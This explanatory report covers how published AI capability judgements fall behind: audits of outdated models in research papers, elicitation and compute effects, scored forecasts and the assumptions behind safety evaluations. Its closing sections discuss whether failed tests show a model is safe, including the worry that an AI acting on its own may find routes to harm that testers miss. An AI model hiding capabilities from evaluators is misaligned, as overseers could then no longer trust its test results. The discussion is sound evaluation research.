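Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. According to Epoch AI, a score has no meaning alone, but a ten-point difference should represent about the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Across 53 models, the index has a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. But one number can't describe every ability. A model specialised in medicine, for example, may be good at medicine and still score low on the index.

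### What the audit of 18,574 papers found

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidate records and included 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted and coded the papers, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand.

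In the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the best model tested was a median of 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the typical paper was about ten months behind. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

The gap varied widely between papers. In 17% of them the researchers had tested the best available model, while in a quarter the gap was at least 16.72 points. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. The gap also grew unevenly over time. The median was only 2.21 points for papers published in 2024, probably because so many of them tested GPT-4 while it was still close to the frontier.

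The audit also covered what researchers told their readers. Some of the figures below come from the 4,766 papers whose full text was available.

| What the researchers wrote | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A conclusion about AI as a class, in the abstract | 52.5% |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% (23 of 1,044 papers on models with a reasoning mode) |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
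| The date of the test, in the full text | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

The first figure is an estimate, corrected for the AI model's labelling errors, with an interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. It depends somewhat on judgement, since one researcher's labels alone would give 50.2% and the other's 58.6%. The trend is clearer, with the odds that an abstract drew a conclusion about AI as a class rising by about 23% a year. Researchers were generalising more while the models they tested fell further behind.

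A team that tests ten leading models from several companies has some grounds for writing about language models in general, but the audit did not separate such papers from those that tested one cheap model. Gringras and Salahshoor also used a stricter measure, counting only papers with three problems at once: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or missing settings, and a conclusion about AI in general with no human comparison. In fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. They propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make it standard to report the missing details.

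### Why the gap is smaller when researchers give the date

When researchers did not give a test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. For 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure.

The assumed delay of 180 days between testing and publication may be too short. If the tests took place a year before publication, the researchers were choosing from older models, and their choices look better. Assuming a 365-day delay reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with stated dates. But papers with stated dates differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers gave a date in 28% of medical papers and only 5% of programming papers, and people careful enough to record the date may also choose better models. The audit data can't separate the effect of a longer delay from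 the effect of these differences.

A long delay before publication would excuse the researchers, but their readers would still get outdated results. A model near the frontier during the test may be far behind it a year later, when the paper appears. If we assume that undated tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap is 14.84 points, which gives a rough idea of what readers face.

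The headline figure also depends on how one treats papers that mention only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If they had assumed the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap would have been 2.21 points. If they had left out every paper with an unversioned mention, it would have been 7.49 points.

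Neither assumption is right for every paper. In 189 cases the full text named the model, and in 119 of those the model was closer to the frontier than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But of 75 such tests run after OpenAI released GPT-4o, 46 used an older model, so the generous assumption can be wrong too. The median paper was behind the frontier under every assumption tried, but how far behind is much less certain.

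### Distance from the truth

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a conclusion is not necessarily wrong because it came from testing a model behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the experiments with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to +0.20).

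The gap between a cheap model and an expensive one can depend on the task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared five cheap models with Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the cheap models, solved 99 of 100 programming problems, and Opus solved 93. On 160 tasks that involved working across several apps, Flash succeeded 49% of the time and Opus 93%. Someone who tested only Flash would have judged correctly what AI could do on the programming problems but badly underestimated what it could do on the app tasks.

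### Two audits that counted time

Iacono measured the age, not the capability, of the newest model in each of 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age at publication was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The newest model in the only laboratory report was 49 days old. Fast publication did not guarantee a recent model. One journal article was published three days after it was accepted, but its newest model was about 287 days old. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

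In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the model families tested had a publicly available successor. Researchers gave the exact model version in only seven records and clearly reran part of the work on a newer model in only three. Iacono suggests ways to keep such claims up to date.

These numbers describe 40 records that Iacono chose for variety and coded alone. Iacono searched with an AI model's help but without a fixed method. All 40 records included an OpenAI model, which may reflect the search as much as the field. "35 of 40" therefore doesn't mean "88% of AI research". Iacono counted the ages from the newest model in each record, which makes them too low where most of the analysis relied on older models.

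A larger study of medical research found that the delay between a model's release and the publication of a study on it is growing. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) collected 11,628 records and could measure the delay for 5,775 of them. The average delay rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

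Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Only half of the trials identified the version they tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because 62% of trials used a discontinued model family and the rest were about as current as other studies. This argument is weaker than it looks because the rest were only 22 trials, and a slow trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new would also count as using a discontinued family by the time it was published.

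### Older models, cheaper models and weak elicitation

A published result can understate what AI can do because the model tested was old, because it was a cheaper version of a better model, or because the researchers did not get its best performance.

Iacono and Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured model age. Gringras and Salahshoor examined the use of cheaper versions by looking at papers whose model had a better sibling, released within 90 days of it and available by the time of the test. They found 4,014 such papers, with a median gap of 12.63 points between the two models. This median is sensitive to the release dates used, because 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and the dates assigned to those two models are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts that pair outside the limit and reduces the median to 8.54. Researchers may have chosen cheaper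 models because of their budgets or limited access, but the audit did not test the reasons.

The index doesn't account for weak elicitation, because Epoch AI uses each model's best score on a benchmark, whatever the settings. A paper that tested the best available model therefore has a gap of zero even if the researchers switched off the model's reasoning and tools. The audit could check only whether researchers reported such settings, and some who didn't report them may still have tested their models well.

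### When small losses multiply

These shortfalls can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine factors, such as the model's age, its reasoning mode and its tools. Suppose each one leaves 90% of the performance that the model would otherwise have had:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

Nine modest losses leave only 39% of the original performance. At 95% each, they leave 63%.

Gringras and Salahshoor also apply the idea to SWE-bench Verified. They start from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and, after nine downgrades, reach 9.9%, about 12% of the original score. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly on the benchmark, and each of those also involves switching to an older model. They estimated the other six from the closest published comparisons, so the 9.9% is an illustration rather than a measured score.

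Multiplying the factors assumes, unrealistically, that each proportional loss is the same regardless of the others. Suppose web search helps a model only when it has enough compute to read the results. Without that compute, losing web search does no further harm, so the total loss is smaller than multiplication suggests. The total loss can also be larger. If a model can solve a problem either by reasoning at length or by running code, losing one of these may hardly affect its performance, but losing both may leave it almost unable to solve the problem.

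Gringras and Salahshoor also picture the settings as ceilings, with the lowest one limiting the result. Nine ceilings at 90% would then leave 90%, rather than the 39% that comes from multiplying them. The same nine numbers could therefore mean a minor shortfall or a severe one, and only tests that change several settings together can show which.

### How much elicitation can change a result

By 2023 there was good evidence that a model could become much more capable after its developer had finished training it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as giving models tools, asking them to think step by step and having them choose the best of several answers. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

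Most of the techniques improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Toolformer, a small model that its developers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computing used for its original training. A judgement about a model can therefore go out of date before anyone releases a new model.

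Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of those papers introduced the techniques they tested, so the researchers had reason to choose tests on which the techniques worked well. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into many models, so the 2023 figures don't show how much a current model would still gain.

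Newer studies have focused on how much computing a model may use during a test, usually measured in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than testers normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Increase | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
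| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

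The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence of whether computing matters there, because the usual budgets were already large and were increased only slightly. HealthBench is the clearest case in which a much larger budget barely helped. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The set-up was also generous, since the models could submit many answers and needed only one to be correct, and in half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was right.

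Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, and make progress look slower than it is.

Models also differ in how much they gain from a higher reasoning setting or a larger token budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 57.8% and 61.5% at every setting. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but whose success rate hardly improved with a much larger budget.

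Sometimes a modest change to the test setup decides the result. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an AI agent limited to 115,000 output tokens succeeded in 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it usually reached the limit before writing anything. With twice the limit, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs. A paper that reported only the first result could have concluded that AI agents can't do this work.

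Extra computing can even lower a score if the test software handles it badly. Yang and colleagues had cheap models write three solutions to each programming problem and then choose one. On average, this scored 8.6 points lower than a single attempt, partly because the models sometimes failed to name a choice and the software then submitted nothing. When the researchers had the software submit the first available solution in those cases, the method scored 3.6 points higher than a single attempt, with the same models, solutions and cost.

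## Whether early judgements err in one direction

Most of the early judgements that people now cite as mistakes underrated AI. But a judgement from 2024 that still holds attracts little attention, so the famous failures can't show how often early judgements fail or whether most of them err in the same direction.

A different set of failures gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI" and counts only one of the five settled ones as a hit. In the other four, the forecasters expected too much too soon, as when Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a list of them will contain many overstatements whatever the average forecaster believes. A fairer test uses forecasts recorded in advance and scored regardless of how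 they turned out.

### Four sets of recorded forecasts

The oldest set comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and the others were superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

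The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The respondents followed AI closely and had high expectations of it. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The third set comes from a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). *AI 2027* describes in detail how AI might progress until it surpasses humans at almost everything, and it includes many numbers that readers could check later. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

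In the most recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) set his own forecasts beside those of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and company leaders. He had made some of his forecasts for a panel of experts and forecasters that has run since June 2025.

In the table, "too slow" means that events outran the forecast.

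| Forecast by | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Tournament, 2022 | Scores reached on three language-model tests | Superforecasters 7% to 20%, experts 21% to 44% | All reached | Too slow |
| Tournament, 2022 | Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 (million tonnes) | Superforecasters 0.32, experts 0.60 | 0.01 | Too fast |
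| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
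| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI 2027 | Pace of progress on all numerical measures | 100% | About 65% by February 2026 | Too fast |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
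| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Company leaders | Various advances, by Todd's rule of thumb | Within 6 months | Within 6 to 18 months | Slightly too fast |

The recorded forecasts of AI capability were more often too slow than too fast, so selection alone doesn't explain the pattern. The tournament gives the clearest evidence because its participants also forecast other technologies. They overestimated carbon capture and how steeply the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall, so their error about AI was not part of a general pessimism about technology.

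The four AI surprises in the tournament shouldn't count as four separate failures, though, because they probably all happened for the same reason: language models improved faster than expected.

### How much the scores depend on timing

Some of the forecasts were close partly by luck. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the median forecast made before the announcement was for the end of 2025 but was already too low by the end of 2024. Respondents who answered afterwards gave much higher figures, and the final median of 40% combines both groups.

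Some of the misses had little to do with anyone's view of AI progress. Respondents were told that the best score on Cybench was 35%, because the survey's organisers didn't know that OpenAI's o1 had scored 45% in a government test. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The revenue question had a similar fault. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, still well short of $30.4 billion but much closer. When a quantity is rising quickly, an out-of-date starting point makes the forecast too low even if the growth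 rate is right.

Todd's comparison has a different problem, because in October he scored many forecasts that were for the end of 2026. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Scoring forecasts early will therefore find too many underestimates. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still turn out too high. Early scoring can't explain a result such as FrontierMath, though, where he predicted 32% and AI reached 94%.

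### The changing grade of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario by pace, meaning the actual change as a percentage of the predicted change over the same period. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a pace of about 19%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at roughly $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion.

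The overall figure of 65% comes from averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For time horizons at 80% success, the grade depends on the version of the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the forecasters' model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

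Even a perfectly judged scenario of this kind might have earned a grade below 100%. The scenario showed powerful AI arriving in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely year, but they also thought it had a better than even chance of arriving later. The 65% grade is therefore not a reliable measure of their overconfidence, because the scenario didn't quite match their forecast.

The grade also went out of date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% by August 2026. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if that was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had not reached until five months later.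 Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by then at under 4%.

METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's acceleration, so actual progress may not be ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But anyone who still cites "65%" as proof that the scenario was too fast is relying on a grade from February.

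### Predictions that ran too far ahead

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was too alarming as a prediction of GPT-2's effects on the world, but OpenAI had never said that serious harm was probable, and the precaution only delayed the full release by nine months.

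The best-known prediction about jobs dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, and hospitals in many countries were short of radiologists when the five years ended. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

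Besides reading images, a radiologist decides which scans a patient needs, discusses results with other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis, so even a correct forecast about reading images would not have justified closing the training programmes. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse.

Company leaders' predictions have tended to come true late. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude's share of Anthropic's own code had passed 90% by September 2026, a year after the six-month deadline. That delay is at the slow end of Todd's rule of thumb, and the figure covers only one AI company, where adoption is probably faster than almost anywhere else.

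### Capability, adoption and harm

Many of these overestimates concerned what would happen once people had the technology. The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark scores fairly well but expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. AI 2027's biggest error was also about public attention, though its authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has acknowledged in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that his 2021 scenario overrated AI propaganda. The warnings about the 2024 elections were also too confident.

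However, adoption sometimes exceeds forecasts. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue, which is a measure of adoption. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though. Companies can buy a lot of AI before economists can detect it in national statistics.

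Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that capability forecasts are far too high when judged by real work. He compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high on the same comparison.

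Naam's argument is compatible with Todd's, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, while Naam looked at messy research tasks. The same forecaster could have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on research tasks. But Naam's evidence doesn't show that AI is generally less useful than people predicted. Few of the recorded forecasts were about the length of real research tasks, and those came mainly from people who expected very rapid progress.

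Forecasts of harm are the hardest to score. The AI Digest respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, but OpenAI had changed its rating system in April, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved for that reason. A high rating is also a decision about safeguards, which the company may take as a precaution. The biology forecasts were too low for a written test and too high for laboratory work.

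### Exponential growth bias

A common explanation for underestimates is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant multiple. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people rising series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to extrapolate each one by intuition. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value.

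People can underestimate growth when they project from the most recent increase. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the series passes 20,000 five steps later. Someone who notices that the last step added 93, and allows for somewhat larger steps, may guess 1,000 and think that a high estimate.

The bias was larger when the series grew faster. Explaining exponential growth to the participants didn't improve their answers, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more data points didn't help either. Economists have since found the bias in household finance, where people underestimate how quickly debts and savings grow. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans pictured the spread of the virus as roughly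 linear. Instructions to avoid the bias helped in their experiments, unlike in the 1975 ones.

The size of the error this bias causes depends on how far ahead people forecast. If a quantity doubles every six months, but a forecaster assumes that it will keep adding the same amount as in the first six months, the forecast will fall further below the actual value in each later six-month period.

| Time ahead | True multiple | Linear forecast | Forecast as a share of the truth |
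|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 years | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 3 years | 64 | 7 | 11% |

This fits part of the record. The one-year forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly fairly close, while the three-year forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much too low. It could also explain why officials and members of the public, who rarely calculate a trend, treat last year's result as a guide to next year's.

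The bias explains much less about forecasters who did the arithmetic. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The established trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case growth was speeding up. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The measurement has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she may have overreacted. But her forecast had allowed for compounding, so if it was too low, she had underestimated the growth rate.

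The same was true of Cotra's influential 2020 forecast of when AI would match humans across the board, which centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the problem mainly to one number. Cotra assumed better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain in efficiency. Cotra had based her figure largely on a single paper about an easy image-recognition task, and had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

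Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether progress would stay on its faster recent trend or fall back to the older one, so he often chose a point halfway between them. He also misread benchmark scores, not realising that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%. That mistake resembles exponential growth bias, but it comes from test scores following an S-curve, which flattens near the top. Someone who corrected for the bias by assuming that scores always accelerate would have made the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, where the survey respondents expected 88%.

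### Incentives and the price of a false alarm

Published judgements can also be too low even when the people making them have accurate private beliefs. Suppose an official loses twice as much standing by raising a false alarm as by missing a real danger. To protect their standing, the official should warn only when the chance of the danger exceeds two thirds, since 2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67. They would therefore give no warning of a danger they privately rate at 60%. If several officials reason like this, the public record will be too reassuring even though none of them misjudged AI.

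Assessors can also have reasons to overstate AI capabilities. OpenAI's researchers thought that missing a biological danger might be much worse than a false alarm, and a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to predict rapid progress. Such incentives may help explain why company leaders were the only group in Todd's comparison to be mostly too optimistic. The scored forecasts can't test this directly, because nobody knows what the leaders privately believed.

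Capability tests also bias early judgements downward, because they give only a lower bound on what a system can do. Better elicitation can raise an estimate but not reduce it. This bias would exist even if everyone understood exponential growth and had no reason to slant their answers.

### What the record supports

The direction of error depends first on the field. Forecasts of AI performance were too low in mathematics and hacking but too high on SWE-bench Verified. Progress on physical work has tended to come later than forecast. In 2016, researchers surveyed 352 AI scientists on 32 milestones. Language and programming advanced faster than the scientists expected, while robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the overall result "just right", but this average hides errors in both directions.

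The further ahead people have forecast AI capabilities measured by benchmarks, the more they have usually underestimated them. The most extreme case is mathematics, where the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by about 28 years. But long-range forecasts about jobs and institutions don't follow this pattern, as the radiology prediction shows, and a reader who raises every old estimate of AI's effects by the same factor will often overestimate them.

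Among forecasters, superforecasters did worst on AI in both the tournament and Todd's comparison, though they were about as accurate as the experts across all the tournament's settled questions. Their habits may suit subjects that change more slowly. In the tournament, a rule that assumed no change and a rule that continued the existing trend both did at least as well as the typical individual. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but didn't beat the trend rule. For AI capabilities, "no change" is a poor rule, and the current trend is a better starting point than an expert's intuition or last year's score.

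Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which compares answers from summer 2025 with those from spring 2026. They may now be closer to the truth, or they may have overcorrected. A reader who raises the new forecasts just because the old ones were too low is assuming that the forecasters haven't already corrected for that error.

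## Conditional claims: saying what a judgement depends on

A conditional claim is a judgement that holds only if stated assumptions hold. Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match humans was far off, but critics could trace most of the error to one assumption about algorithms because she had written it down. A complete conditional claim includes the assumption, the judgement and a sign that would show the assumption had failed, though the sign is the easiest of the three to leave out.

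### The NCSC's undefined breakthrough

| Part | In the NCSC's assessment of January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the next two years |
| Judgement | For example, more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations unlikely before 2025 |
| Sign of failure | None stated |

The NCSC gave a good reason for watching the assumption: a breakthrough could greatly affect how attackers write malware and exploit unknown software flaws. But it wrote only that the assumption "should be kept under review", not who should review it or what they should look for. Its glossary defines transformative AI almost circularly, as an advanced system "with transformative impact on society". The one example, artificial general intelligence, sets a very high threshold.

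The analysts came closest to naming a sign that their assumption had failed near the end, where they wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging cyber operations would show that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. But they had already judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks even without a breakthrough, so a rise in attacks would have fitted the forecast whether or not the assumption held.

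So nobody could have said with confidence when the condition failed, or whether it did. One reader might pick April 2025, when a model first completed one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Another might pick April 2026, three months after the two years ended, when Claude Mythos Preview crossed a whole simulated network. A third could argue that nothing before 2026 was transformative. One more usable sign, based on the NCSC's own reason for concern, would be a credible report that an AI model had found and exploited an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help.

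The agency handled a different assumption better. It judged that advanced uses would depend on expertise, equipment, time and money, but added a "realistic possibility" that these would matter less as better models spread. Readers could tell from this that the assumption had a 40% to 50% chance of weakening, although not by when.

### What happens to the odds when the condition disappears

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event has a 30% chance of happening without a breakthrough and an 80% chance with one, and that a breakthrough itself has a 30% chance. The overall chance of the event is

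0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 21% + 24% = 45%

An analyst might put a risk at 30% if there is no breakthrough, and at 45% once the chance of a breakthrough is included. On the official yardstick, 30% is "unlikely" and 45% is a "realistic possibility". The analyst can accurately write "unlikely, assuming no breakthrough", but anyone who shortens this to "unlikely" understates the overall risk.

How much the shortening misleads depends on how likely the assumption is to fail:

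| Chance of a breakthrough | Overall chance of the event | Term on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Unlikely |
| 10% | 35% | Unlikely |
| 30% | 45% | Realistic possibility |
| 50% | 55% | Likely |
| 100% | 80% | Highly likely |

If a breakthrough has less than a 10% chance, dropping the condition does little harm. Readers can't tell whether that is the case unless the writer also gives the chance that the assumption will fail, and the NCSC didn't give the chance of a breakthrough.

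### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

Test results depend on assumptions too, and testers often leave them unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that must hold before anyone can conclude from a failed test that an existing model is safe.

| Assumption | What has to be true | If people misuse the model | If the AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
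| Comprehensive threat modelling | Testers have considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable | Much harder, since an AI may notice routes that people miss |
| Valid proxies | A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable, with expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify |
| Adequate elicitation | Testers have brought out the abilities that matter | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify |

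GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5% on exploiting software flaws shows how the elicitation assumption can fail. The proxy assumption is easier to misread. It concerns only models that fail the proxy, so it would break if a model did badly on a written virology test and still gave an attacker decisive help. OpenAI's o3 did very well on such a test, so it isn't a counterexample, even though novices with AI still mostly failed in the laboratory.

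Judgements about future models depend on seven more assumptions. Testers must foresee new kinds of threat, and models must always acquire certain warning abilities before the dangerous ones. The tests must measure those warning abilities properly and get models to show them in full. The gap between the warning abilities and the dangerous ones must be long enough for a test to fall within it. Testers must also track everything that improves models and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart think this tracking may be feasible, but that nobody can currently justify relying on the warning abilities or the gap. In their follow-up paper, they add that one technical advance could produce the warning ability and the dangerous one together.

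Anthropic ran into two of these problems in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. In an October 2024 review of that year, the company reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy, and it said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, which may well be right for the models of 2024, but it had been relying on a buffer it could not measure.

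Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and have outside experts review the justifications. If a justification fails, they think nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests, and developers of high-risk systems should stop. The requirement to stop is contentious because it would probably halt work on frontier models, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves think several of the assumptions can't be justified today. But one can support disclosure without supporting the halt, and a published list of assumptions would improve an assessment even if no regulator acted on it.

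Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned AI as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", so a critic can dispute one claim instead of the overall verdict. It also lists limitations, such as the chance that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

### If-then commitments

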